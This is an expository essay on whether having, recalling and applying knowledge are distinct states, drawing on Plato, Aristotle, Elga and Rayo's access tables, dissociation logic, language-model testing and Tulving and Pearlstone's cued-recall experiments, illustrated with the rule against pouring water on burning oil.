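# Stored Information, Recall and Applied Knowledge as States of Knowing

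## What it means to have, recall and apply knowledge

In everyday speech, knowing something can mean having learned it, being able to state it, or acting on it when the occasion comes. These usually go together, but not always. A student may be unable to recall a date she learned last year, and a doctor who could name a rare disease on an exam may overlook it in a patient. Philosophers since Plato have tried to describe such gaps, psychologists measure them in experiments on memory and learning, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) find similar gaps in language models, the programs behind chatbots. They disagree about whether the gaps reflect distinct states of knowing or a single state tested in different ways.

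The kitchen safety rule never to pour water on burning oil is a small example of the gaps between having, recalling and applying knowledge. The rule goes against habit. *How to put out a deep fat fire*, from the Norwegian safety site Sikker hverdag, describes water as what people normally use on a fire but the last thing to use on this kind. London Fire Brigade's *What to do if a pan catches fire?* warns that water could create a fireball. The safety bodies agree about water but differ on whether to use a lid. *Recipe for Safer Cooking*, from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), tells cooks to slide a lid over the flames, turn off the heat and leave the lid in place until the pan cools. London Fire Brigade prefers that people not fight the fire at all, and advises them to leave the room, close the door and call the emergency services.

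Suppose one person read the rule once, on a leaflet, and cannot recall it when a friend asks how to deal with a pan fire. A second, the reciter, states it correctly whenever someone asks. A third, a cook, reaches for the lid when the oil catches fire.

Stored information is information that a person, animal or model retains, whether or not its holder can produce it at the moment. The leaflet reader has stored information if she retains anything from the leaflet. The reciter shows recall, which means producing stored information in answer to a question or cue that does not contain it. Recall differs from recognition, which means judging whether a given answer is correct. The leaflet reader might well pick "cover it with a lid" from a list of four answers. Ready recall is quick and works across different wordings and cues. Someone who can answer "What should you never pour on burning oil?"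 but not "How do you put out a chip pan?" has recall without ready recall. The cook shows applied knowledge, which is information that guides judgement or action in a suitable situation without anyone pointing out that it is relevant. The question, cue or situation that calls for a piece of information is called the elicitation condition, and for the cook it is the fire itself rather than a question.

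### Plato and Aristotle on possession and use

Plato distinguishes possessing knowledge from having it in the dialogue *Theaetetus*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* dates to about 369 BC. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, Socrates asks whether anyone who adds five and seven in his head ever gets eleven, and Theaetetus replies that many people do. This is puzzling because they know both eleven and twelve, yet mistake one for the other. Socrates answers that a person can possess something without having it, as a man does when he owns a cloak but isn't wearing it. He then compares the mind to an aviary, empty in childhood, to which a person adds a bird for each piece of knowledge. Catching a bird for the first time is learning. Catching it again inside the aviary is recalling something learned long before,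 and a person can make a mistake at this stage by catching the wrong bird.

Socrates soon abandons the aviary model. If error comes from catching the wrong bird, then a person errs through his own knowledge, which Socrates calls the height of absurdity in the Perseus text. Theaetetus proposes that the aviary also contains birds of ignorance. But a hunter who catches one will take it for knowledge, and explaining that mistake seems to require a second aviary, containing knowledge about the birds in the first, and so on without end. The objection counts against the aviary as a theory of error but doesn't affect the distinction between possessing knowledge and having it.

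Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, distinguishes three senses in which someone is a knower. In the first, every human being is a knower, because humans are the kind of being that can learn. In a stronger sense, a knower is someone who has learned grammar, for example, and can use that knowledge at will if nothing external prevents him. In the most proper sense, a knower is someone who is using the knowledge now, as when he knows that this letter is an A. Instruction takes a person from being able to learn to having knowledge. The step from having knowledge to using it is different, and Aristotle thinks it is wrong to call it an alteration, just as a builder is not altered when he builds.

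That account fits the reciter better than the leaflet reader, who wants the rule but cannot get it. Book 7 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* is closer to her case, although its subject is people who act against their own better judgement. Aristotle writes that someone asleep, mad or drunk has knowledge in one sense but not in another, and that strong emotion puts people in a similar condition. He adds that speaking fluently does not prove that someone has knowledge. Drunk people recite verses of Empedocles, and beginners string together the phrases of a subject they do not yet know, since knowledge "must become part of oneself, and that takes time." He also suggests that a person can hold a rule and still fail to act on it because she has the general premise (dry food is good for humans) but lacks, or fails to use, the particular one (this food is dry). Similarly, a reciter who throws water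 on a pan fire may have the rule exactly right but never think "this is burning oil."

### Three readings of the difference

On one reading, the leaflet reader, the reciter and the cook are in different kinds of states. Being able to say the rule and being disposed to act on it would then be separate achievements. Each would develop and fail in its own way, and teaching someone one would not guarantee the other.

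On a second reading, the three people differ only in how firmly they hold the rule. The leaflet reader holds it weakly, the reciter more firmly, and the cook firmly enough to use it amid smoke and panic. Stored information, recall and applied knowledge would then refer to ranges on a single scale, as "warm" and "hot" refer to ranges of temperature.

The three may also differ in how they reach the information. Each may hold the same rule but be able to reach it only in some situations. The reciter reaches it when asked a question, and the cook when flames appear. Psychologists draw a related distinction between information that is available, meaning it is in memory, and information that is accessible, meaning the present cues can bring it out. Some philosophers go further and describe a person's knowledge with a table of what she can reach in each situation.

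This last reading relies on the idea of memory as a store, which needs qualifying. Frise (2023), in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, explains that philosophers call a belief "stored" or "dispositional" when its holder is not recollecting it at the time, as is true of nearly all beliefs nearly all of the time. He also reports that the prevailing view of memory has moved from the archive, where remembering retrieves unchanged content, towards construction, where remembering generates new content. The case for construction is clearest for memories of events in one's own past, whereas the rule about oil is a general fact. Still, "stored information" should not imply an intact sentence somewhere in the head. The term requires only that something remains that makes a later success possible.

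### How evidence could decide between them

A failed test is weak evidence that knowledge is absent. If the leaflet reader cannot recall the rule, she may have lost it, or the question may have been a poor cue. She might still recognise the answer, or relearn the rule faster than someone who never saw it. To conclude that she retains nothing, an experimenter must assume that the test would have detected anything she retained, which is hard to establish. Research on perception without awareness has had this problem for decades. Experimenters try to show that an image too brief to see still speeds up a response (an indirect measure), while the viewer's ability to report the image (a direct measure) is exactly zero. In *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, Schmidt and Biafora (2023) think that some demonstrations succeed, but they record repeated complaints that the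 evidence for zero is seldom convincing.

Their paper adds two cautions that also apply to the kitchen. First, the tests being compared must concern the same thing. "What should you never pour on burning oil?" tests knowledge about water, whereas reaching for a lid depends on knowing about lids, and a person could easily know one without the other. Second, someone may pass a test without having the knowledge it is meant to detect. A viewer asked whether a hidden shape was a square or a diamond may answer correctly by watching for a flicker at one spot on the screen, without ever seeing the shape. Similarly, a cook may grab the lid because it was the nearest object.

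Most arguments for separate states rest on dissociations, results in which one ability suffers or changes and another does not. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the standard form to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955 Teuber considered patients with temporal lobe damage who had trouble telling things apart by sight but not by touch. He saw that this single dissociation might show only that sight is more vulnerable than touch, so he asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere and the reverse pattern, to make a double dissociation.

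A single dissociation can easily arise from one state, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose that each person holds the rule with some strength *s*, that each test has a difficulty *d*, and that the chance of passing is 1/(1 + e^−(s − d)), which rises from near 0 to near 1 as strength increases relative to difficulty. Suppose also that stating the rule has difficulty 1 and acting on it in a fire has difficulty 3.

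| Strength of the rule | Chance of stating it when asked | Chance of acting on it in a fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 73% |
| 6 | 99% | 95% |

A person whose strength falls from 6 to 4 loses 4 points on stating and 22 on acting. An observer with only the scores might report that forgetting harms applied knowledge but not recall, although the example contains only one quantity and two tests of unequal difficulty. Two influences can also seem to work on different abilities. A first lesson that raises people from 0 to 2 adds 46 points to stating and 22 to acting, while a refresher that raises them from 4 to 6 adds 4 points to stating and 22 to acting. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) made the general point in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, in which a variable affects one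 task and not another.

The table cannot yield a case in which one person is better than another at stating the rule but worse at acting on it. The reciter who throws water and a cook who always smothers the flames but cannot state the rule would be such a pair. Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for this kind of crossing, which they call reversed association, meaning any relation between two tasks in which the scores do not simply rise, or simply fall, together. In Schmidt and Biafora's version, one measure goes up across conditions while the other goes down. No single source that raises both measures can explain that, and the test does not require anyone to score zero.

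A good deal of evidence does not meet the stricter standard. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) re-examined experiments that had been cited as proof of two kinds of reasoning, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. They plotted scores on one task against scores on the other and checked whether the points could lie on a single rising or falling curve. Most of the original papers did not report how much scores varied, so they had to assume a figure. Under the most favourable assumption, 6 of 16 tests indicated more than one underlying variable; with larger but still plausible variation, none did. These were studies of reasoning, not memory, and failing to rule out one variable does not prove that there is only one. But people make the same inference that failed there when they conclude from "she can say it and does not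 do it" that there are two states of knowing.

Psychologists disagree about how much a real double dissociation would establish. Reisberg, in the textbook supplement *Double dissociations*, treats it as settling that two forms of memory differ in type and not merely in fragility. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, argues against such confidence. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. This does not show that people have two digestive systems, because one system handles both foods and differs only in some late chemical detail. A double dissociation can also arise because people use back-up methods. Someone with an injured right hand cannot write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left, and someone with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit, even though both tasks normally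 use the same hand and the same legs.

Chater is right about separate systems, but his allergy example does refute the idea that prawns and peanuts differ only in how hard they are to digest. Similarly, the one-scale reading would be refuted if some people could reliably state what they could not act on, and others the reverse. That would still leave open whether there are two kinds of state or one body of information with several routes to it. Davies describes the whole procedure as inference to the best explanation, with no special rule of logic behind it, and we have to choose between the two remaining readings in the same way. If a change of cue restores the missing ability and the person learns nothing new, the information was there and the problem was the route to it. If people can learn or lose one ability without the other, and no change of cue restores the missing one, separate kinds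 of state look more likely. Defenders of the routes reading can always say that nobody has yet tried the right cue, which is both an advantage and a weakness of that reading.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. It generates whole answers by adding one fragment after another. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers, often many billions of them. To train the model, developers run it on an enormous collection of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the parameters slightly after each comparison. Further rounds of training reward useful answers. If the training text included leaflets about pan fires, whatever remains of them is in the values of the parameters, not in a separate file. These values normally stay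 fixed once people start using the model.

The prompt is the text that a user or another program supplies. The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one time, including the prompt and what the model has generated so far. Each stage of the model's computation on this text produces further numbers, which make up its internal activity. This activity changes with every prompt, while the parameters stay the same.

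The terms used for people also apply to language models, with one complication. A model that answers "What should I never pour on burning oil?" without help shows recall, since the question does not contain the answer. If the user has pasted a leaflet containing the answer into the prompt, or the model has found it through a web search, the same reply shows only that the model can use text in its context window. To test for applied knowledge, a tester needs a request that doesn't state the rule, such as a message from someone whose chip pan is on fire and who asks for the quickest way to fill a bucket. A good reply warns the person not to pour water on the fire.

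Many current models also generate thinking, which is text that serves as intermediate steps before the final answer. The model may write the rule there first, after which the rule is in the context window. A tester who reads only the final answer cannot tell whether the model used the rule directly or wrote it out first.

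## Philosophical arguments for one state of knowing or several

### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

A dispositional belief is one a person holds without recalling it at the time, while an occurrent belief is a thought she is consciously endorsing. *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012) describes a dispositional belief as information available to the mind for endorsement. An adult knows even while asleep that seven and five make twelve, and has known it since childhood, though she has thought about it only occasionally. If knowledge required occurrent belief, people would know very little.

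Gilbert Ryle gave a well-known dispositional account of belief in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In a passage that Schwitzgebel (2010) quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Ryle says that believing the ice is dangerously thin means being ready to say so and to agree when others do, but also skating warily and warning other skaters. If Ryle is right, stating a fact and acting on it are two signs of the same belief, and knowing is a single state that shows itself in many ways. A skater who says the ice is thin and then races across it has only part of what the belief normally involves.

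Robert Audi drew a finer distinction in a 1994 article, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, between beliefs a person already has and those she is only disposed to form. A woman who learned last year that water makes an oil fire worse still believes it while she is thinking about something else. Another woman has never considered whether a wet tea towel weighs more than a dry one. On Audi's account she does not yet believe that it does, but she will as soon as the question comes up. Both women would answer instantly, so their answers alone would not show which of them had learned the fact beforehand. Rose and Schaffer's definition covers both cases. They count simple sums that a person has never considered among her dispositional beliefs, and accept that she may have infinitely many such beliefs, which she cannot have stored one by one.

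A disposition also needs a trigger, and it is hard to say which triggers count. Some epistemologists think that a stored belief is justified because its holder is disposed to recollect it, but Frise argues that it is not clear enough when a person has such a disposition. The leaflet reader from the kitchen example may recollect the rule when someone mentions fireballs but not when a friend asks how to deal with a pan fire.

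In 1966 Colin Radford described a case in which someone seems to have knowledge without belief. As Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel retell it in *Knowing Without Believing* (2011), a student named Jean is certain that he knows no English history. Asked for dates, he gets many right, including Queen Elizabeth's death in 1603, though he feels he is guessing. He is surprised by his success and concludes that he does know some English history. Radford found it plausible that Jean had known the date without believing it.

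In a variant discussed by Rose and Schaffer, Kate has memorised the date for a test but panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left. Her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", which feels to her like a guess. They reply that Kate lacks only the occurrent belief. She still has the information from her studies, it presumably guides her answer, and she may well recall it calmly later in the day. Panic masks her disposition to endorse the date, much as careful packaging masks a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking when struck.

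Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel then surveyed members of the public about five such stories. Most said the character knew the fact, but only a minority said the character believed it. Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to bring out the dispositional sense of "believe" and reversed the result. Both surveys tested how people use the English words "know" and "believe", so they could not show what a panicking student retains.

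The case is more useful for what it implies about recall. Jean shows recall, since he gets enough dates right that luck is an unlikely explanation, but he doesn't feel that he is remembering. If asked beforehand, he would have said he knew no English history. A person's own report of what they know is therefore another test, which they can fail while passing others.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask when someone can access a piece of information, rather than whether she has it. They start with reverse telephone books, which list people by number instead of by name and which computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. A reverse book contains the same entries as an ordinary one, but its owner can find the name behind a number in seconds, whereas the owner of an ordinary book might have to read hundreds of pages.

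Human memory can be one-sided in the same way. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden in flat 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. But if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he tries to remember and cannot answer. If believing something means being able to answer questions about it, Jack should be able to answer both questions if he believes that the person in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, and neither if he does not.

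One could avoid this problem by saying that Jack has no such belief until he hears her name, and then quickly acquires it. Elga and Rayo ask what about his prior state of mind makes the belief so easy to acquire. The natural answer is that he had a memory, which became a belief when he recalled it. Storing something and believing it would then be two different states. But anyone who gives this answer still has to specify which memories Jack can recall under which conditions, and Elga and Rayo think that no adequate description of his mind can avoid doing so.

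They supply the description with an access table. In mathematical terms it is a function *A* that assigns to each elicitation condition *c* the information *A*(*c*) that the person can use at once in that condition. Part of Jack's table looks like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information Jack can reach |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the flat | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
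| Someone gives him a flat number and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

A full table would have an entry for every other condition that Jack might meet.

The same device applies to the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in the letters MT. The answer is "dreamt". Anyone who can spell the word already knew, in a sense, that it ends that way, yet the puzzle still takes effort. Elga and Rayo suggest that the solver had the information all along, and could use it to write the word or to confirm that "dreamt" ends in MT. When she solves the puzzle, she becomes able to use it for a new purpose. She could recognize the answer before she could recall it. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that some philosophers will say she also learns something new. They doubt it, but do not argue the point there.

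A table of this kind is meant to predict what people do as well as what they say. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, put a probability function *P*<sub>c</sub> in each row and propose that a person in condition *c* should choose whatever has the highest expected utility according to *P*<sub>c</sub>. Take the reciter, who can state the rule about burning oil but throws water on a real fire. Suppose he values a fire put out with water at 10, a fire put out with a lid at 5 (he has to find the lid), and a fireball at −100. When a friend asks him what to do, he puts the probability that water will cause a fireball at 95%. Throwing water is then worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so he recommends the lid. In front of a real fire, he does not recall the rule and acts as though the probability were 2%. Throwing water is now worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, which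 is more than the 5 for using the lid, so he throws water.

This rule makes both of the reciter's choices rational, which seems too generous. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, points out that a person can go wrong by failing to apply the right information. In his example, he is working on his comments after promising to collect the children from school. If the promise does not come to mind, continuing to work may be the best choice by the probabilities he is using, but he ought to have been using others. The table can record that he lacks applied knowledge in that moment, but not that he should have had it.

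### The three states in one table

A table can show the kitchen example with one column for each person. All the entries concern the fact that water makes an oil fire worse. The cook here acts correctly but cannot state the rule.

| Elicitation condition | Leaflet reader | Reciter | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right answer from a list | Can reach it | Can reach it | Can reach it |
| "What should you never pour on burning oil?" | Cannot | Can reach it | Cannot |
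| "How do you put out a chip pan?" | Cannot | Can reach it | Cannot |
| Oil catches fire | Cannot | Cannot | Can reach it |

Recall corresponds to the two rows with questions, and ready recall requires success in both. Applied knowledge corresponds to the row with the fire. Stored information has no row of its own, but if the fact appears anywhere in a person's column, she must have stored it, or at least enough to work it out.

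The reciter and this cook form the crossed pair that a single scale of strength cannot produce but the table can represent. Elga and Rayo describe a similar pair of eyewitnesses. One confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps the police artist to draw a fat man without a beard. The other picks men without beards but produces sketches of bearded ones. Both witnesses are confused, but the difference between them appears only when each belief is tied to a condition. Because the witnesses are invented, they show only that such people are conceivable. Experiments are needed to find out whether any exist.

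Elga and Rayo also say that an access table specifies what information someone can use and when, but not the mechanism. The cook might have one copy of the rule, which he can use when he sees flames but not when he is questioned. He might equally have a motor habit in one part of the brain and a forgotten sentence in another. The table is the same in both cases. Elga and Rayo consider this an advantage, because it lets them ascribe the same information to creatures whose minds work in very different ways. But it also means that a table cannot show whether there are separate kinds of state or several routes to one body of information, since both hypotheses have to explain the same pattern.

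Elga and Rayo would ascribe a belief to such a person when the table predicts enough of the dispositions that ordinarily go with it, an idea they borrow from Schwitzgebel. They reject the simpler answer that she believes whatever appears in at least one row. Schwitzgebel's example is Juliet, who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous judgements of people are systematically racist. He calls her state an in-between belief. Elga and Rayo's account is close to Ryle's view of belief, except that the table sets out the gaps in a person's dispositions condition by condition.

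### How many conditions there are

Someone could give Jack separate rows for questions asked on a Tuesday, by strangers, and in a corridor. If she filled in each row by watching what Jack does, her table would fit his behavior perfectly but explain none of it. Elga and Rayo cite Norby, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, for the worry that conditions drawn too finely turn a table into a list of very specific dispositions. Egan raises a version of this worry. Some pairing of information with situations will always match what a person does, and many pairings will if the person's values can also change from row to row. For example, the reciter may throw water because the rule does not occur to him, or because it does but panic makes him value acting at once.

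Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions must be fine enough to account for as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough for the table to remain a reasonably systematic description of those dispositions. Separate rows for different days of the week would lengthen Jack's table without capturing anything new about him. Merging his two rows into one would hide the difference that needs explaining.

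The two requirements rule out silly rows, but they do not determine whether "someone asks a question about oil fires" is one condition or twenty, one for each wording. Elga and Rayo leave open whether there is a fact about which table a person really has, or only tables that are more or less fruitful for a theorist to use. On their account, "recall" and "applied knowledge" are names for groups of rows, and there could be good reasons to draw the groups differently. The obvious way to justify a group is to find that people who succeed in one of its rows usually succeed in the others. The line between questions and fires is worth drawing if people who can answer one wording can nearly always answer the others, but their answers are a poor guide to what they do in a fire. It is not worth drawing if success varies as much from wording to wording as from questions to fires.

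### Access without storage, and storage without access

Access tables make storage less important, because, as Elga and Rayo point out, a person can use a piece of information quickly without having represented it explicitly in advance. They borrow Rohit Parikh's analogy of book buyers who care only that a book arrives quickly, not whether the seller ships it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. Similarly, someone can confirm from the spelling of "dreamt" that it ends in MT without ever having stored that fact as a separate item.

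If we accept this, a correct answer does not prove that the person had stored that answer, because she may have produced it from other things she had stored, as Audi's second woman does with the tea towel. That is compatible with the weak sense of "stored" used so far, but it removes any sharp boundary between retrieving a fact and inferring it quickly, and it leaves no clear answer to how many facts she has stored. It also suggests a test. An answer produced from other information should disappear when she loses that information, whereas a separately stored fact could survive. For example, someone who forgot how to spell "dreamt" but still insisted that it ends in MT must have stored the ending separately.

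Conversely, a system can contain information that it can never use. Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, takes an example from Robert Stalnaker, who imagined a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. A third compares the two results, and the machine outputs only whether the sum is odd or even. It gives the same output for two even numbers as for two odd ones. So nothing the machine does depends on whether the first number is even, although one of its parts registers this.

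Onofri uses the example to define access. A system has access to a piece of information, in a given condition and for a given behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information in that condition. By this definition the machine cannot access the first number's evenness in any condition, so that information would not appear in any row of its access table. The same could be true of a person. Suppose the leaflet reader fails every question, with or without a list of answers to choose from, yet relearns the rule faster than someone who never saw it, as people sometimes do in memory experiments. Her faster relearning shows that she retained something, but the rule appears nowhere in her table, because Elga and Rayo use "accessible" to mean immediately available. Of the three terms, stored information is therefore the only one that an access table cannot define.

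### Failing to put the pieces together

A row in an access table can contain several facts that together imply something the person has not noticed. This creates the account's most technical difficulty, because Elga and Rayo prefer to describe information by the possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that it leaves open. Suppose that in every world left open for you, it rains and rain means that today's match is off. Then the match is off in all of those worlds, so you count as having that information too. The same holds for every consequence of what you know, however remote. This is a problem because real people do not know every theorem that follows from axioms they accept. Philosophers call it the problem of logical omniscience.

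Requiring people to respect only the obvious consequences does not help. Let *q*(*A*) be a person's degree of confidence in a sentence *A*, and suppose *A*<sub>1</sub> obviously implies *A*<sub>2</sub>, which obviously implies *A*<sub>3</sub>, and so on up to *A*<sub>n</sub>. Respecting each step means being at least as confident in the later sentence as in the earlier one. Then *q*(*A*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ *q*(*A*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ … ≤ *q*(*A*<sub>n</sub>), so the person also respects the step from *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub>, even if an expert would need hours to prove it.

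Elga and Rayo's solution is fragmentation, an idea they take from Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this view, a mind contains several bodies of belief, each coherent in itself, and different ones guide the person in different situations. A person can therefore have premises in different rows of an access table without ever combining them. Lewis recalled once thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never noticed the contradiction because his beliefs about the street and the railway guided him on different occasions.

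Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object that this only moves the problem inside the fragments. Suppose a logic student has two premises and a couple of simple rules of inference in mind at once, in the same fragment. The premises are true and the rules valid in every world that fragment leaves open, so every conclusion the rules can yield from the premises is also true in those worlds. The student would then know everything that follows from those premises by those rules, including enormously complicated sentences.

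Bjerring and Tang consider several replies that Elga and Rayo could give. The first is that the premises and the rules are never in the same fragment. But then the theory could not predict that anyone will draw even the simplest conclusion, and Elga and Rayo want ordinary people to count as logically competent. The second is that the student knows a rule in general without recognising particular instances of it, which Bjerring and Tang find hard to believe of someone who understands each sentence involved. The third is that the conclusion does not count as obvious because it is not yet salient to her, meaning that she is not attending to it. But it is unclear why she would not attend to a conclusion that consists only of sentences she already has in mind.

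The objection matters for applied knowledge as well as for logic. Aristotle held that people fail to act on a rule because they lack, or do not use, the particular premise that brings the case under it. A table can easily represent a reciter who thinks of the rule only in conversation and sees the burning oil only in the kitchen. A reciter who has both thoughts in the kitchen but does not connect them is much harder to represent. This difficulty comes from describing information by possible worlds, not from the table itself, and Elga and Rayo intend the format to work with finer-grained entries too. A row that listed sentences could contain both premises without the conclusion, but the format would then not ensure that people draw even trivial inferences.

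Schwarz's blog post *Logical omniscience* makes a different criticism of fragmentation. He agrees that the problem is often one of access rather than ignorance. When he makes a chess move that allows checkmate in two, he already knew each step of the explanation he later hears. But he thinks dividing the mind into fragments is still a crude simplification. A typical player can combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models Schwarz knows of do not account for that. He thinks the general difficulty is retrieving information in the format a task requires from a memory that stores it in many formats. Retrieval may fail because the conversion is too hard or because the relevant part of memory is poorly indexed. He doubts that any simple, systematic model will capture all these kinds of failure.

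Onofri instead explains such failures by how a system processes the information it has. He imagines a machine that tries to turn one formula into another within a fixed time. It may get from a first formula to a second, and from the second to a third, but run out of time when it has to go from the first to the third. This can happen even if the machine has a single body of belief, because its time and computing power are limited. Onofri proposes to explain every case of limited access this way, but his examples do not establish that much, since a mind could be both fragmented and slow.

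Schwarz and Onofri give some support to the idea that knowing comes in degrees, because combining eight facts takes more work than combining two, and a person with more time will get further. But the relevant degree is how much effort a given task takes, and that can differ from task to task. Jack would need no effort to get from the name to the flat and a great deal to get from the flat to the name.

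### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle argued that skill does not consist in knowing facts. Suppose a person had to consider a suitable rule before doing anything intelligently. Considering rules can itself be done well or badly. A cook might think of the wrong rule, or misjudge whether the right one fits the situation. To consider rules intelligently, he would first have to consider a rule about which rules to consider, and before that another, so he would never act. People do act intelligently, so some intelligent action must happen without first consulting rules. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different in kind from knowing that something is the case, so there are at least two kinds of knowing.

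Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that the regress arises only if people must consider a fact before using it, and that they need not. They cite Carl Ginet's example of someone who opens a door by turning the knob. She acts on her knowledge that the door opens that way without first formulating it to herself. The regress refutes the idea that people must consult their knowledge before they act, but leaves open whether knowledge of facts guides them directly.

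Stanley and Williamson then propose that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. To know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of doing it, that this is a way to ride a bicycle. They anticipate the objection that a beginner watching a cyclist can point and say truly, "That is a way to ride a bicycle," and still be unable to ride. So they add that the rider must think of the way under a practical mode of presentation, roughly, as something to do and not only as something to observe. On this view there is a single kind of knowledge, which is always knowledge of facts. But the difference between the rider and the beginner now depends on the practical mode of presentation, so the proposal is only as informative as the account of that mode.

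Elga and Rayo offer such an account, suggesting that having information under a practical mode of presentation could amount to having it available for performing certain actions. The rows of the table then differ in how the person answers rather than in what someone asks her. One of their examples is a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder that makes it hard to recognise things by sight. She can neither describe the angle of a slot nor turn a card to match it, but when she reaches out to put the card into the slot, she turns it correctly. On this account, Ryle is right that being able to state a fact does not bring the skill with it, and Stanley and Williamson may be right that both the statement and the skill involve the same fact. How many states there are depends on how many kinds of access one wants to distinguish.

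None of these philosophers was writing about quite what "applied knowledge" means here. A cook may know how to smother a fire, and do it at once if someone shouts "Lid!", yet freeze when he is alone. He has the skill but fails to use it, as the reciter does with the sentence. The gap between having knowledge and applying it therefore occurs within knowing how as well as knowing that, and neither Ryle's distinction nor its rejection would explain it. It is better to treat a fire with a shouted instruction and a fire without one as separate conditions, whether the cook has a fact or a skill.

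Elga and Rayo give two everyday examples that point in different directions. One is the question of whether your usual way of tying your shoes involves looping the lace around your right thumb. Many people cannot answer until they tie a shoe or imagine tying one, and they can then answer without having been taught anything in between. That is what we should expect if there is one body of information and the question was a poor way to access it.

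Cycling is harder to explain in this way. To turn right, a cyclist typically begins by steering left. All competent cyclists do this, but most of them describe the opposite when they explain how to turn. Elga and Rayo simply enter contrary information in the two rows. But if a route had failed, the cyclists should hesitate or say nothing, and instead they confidently give a wrong answer. They must get it from somewhere other than the information that guides their hands, perhaps by reasoning from how a car steers. Speech and action therefore seem to draw on different information here, and it would take an experiment to find out whether any cue, such as imagining a turn in slow motion, can help cyclists describe it correctly.

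## Memory experiments that separate storage from recall

Someone who can't say how she ties her shoes until she picks up a lace must have had the information all along. To show this in an experiment, researchers give two groups the same material and treat them alike until the test, when they change only the cue. If one group recalls more, the difference cannot lie in what they stored. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone of the University of Toronto used this method in the 1960s and introduced the terms "available" for information that is stored and "accessible" for information that can be recalled.

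### Words that return with a cue

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, reported results from 929 high-school students. Each student heard one recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words, with 1, 2 or 4 words per category. The recording named each category before its words, so a student might hear "crimes" followed by "treason" and "theft". Students were told to remember the words but not the category names. For the test, half the students in each class had booklets of blank numbered lines, and the other half had booklets that also listed the category names. No student knew beforehand which kind of test to expect.

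Students given the category names recalled more words from all nine kinds of list, although the difference was too small to be reliable for 12 words in groups of four. The difference grew with the length of the list and shrank as the categories got larger. For 48 words from 48 categories, students recalled about 35 words with the names and about 16 without them, a difference of 19.8 words, or 126%. For 24 words in groups of four, they recalled an average of 15.1 words with the names and 13.4 without them.

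Both halves of a class heard the same words under the same instructions before opening their booklets, so on average they must have had the same information in memory, organised in the same way. The students without category names had therefore stored many words that they did not write down. Tulving and Pearlstone called these words available but not accessible. They thought comparing recall with recognition would have been less informative, because a recognition test gives people the word itself. Students who saw the category name "crimes" still had to produce "treason" from memory.

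All the students then took a second test with the category names. Those who had already had the names recalled about as many words as before (an average of 21.20, compared with 21.17). Those seeing the names for the first time recalled more words than before from every kind of list except lists of 12 words in groups of four. Tulving and Pearlstone did not rely on this second result, because the first test might itself have changed what students had in memory.

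Someone who has forgotten the list may also guess a word correctly from its category name, such as "bomb" for "weapons". Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of such guesses from norms that recorded which words people think of when they hear a category name. For the list of 24 words in groups of four, students given the names wrote 3.1 more words each, right and wrong together, than students without them. The average word on that list had a 5.2% chance of coming to mind from its category alone, so guessing would explain about 3.1 × 0.052 = 0.16 extra correct words. Students given the names actually wrote 1.7 more correct words each, over ten times that estimate.

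This rules out guessing from the category alone, but the cue may still have supplied part of the answer. Suppose a student retains only that one word had two syllables and referred to something loud. Those details and the cue "weapons" may together be enough for her to produce "cannon", though neither would be enough alone. She would then have stored something about the word, but not necessarily the word itself.

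The category names worked mainly by reminding students of categories they would otherwise have missed. Once students had recalled at least one word from a category, the names made no difference to how many they recalled from it. Across the six kinds of list with more than one word per category, students with and without the names both averaged 2.32 words per recalled category. Tulving and Pearlstone inferred that reaching a category and recalling the words in it are independent processes.

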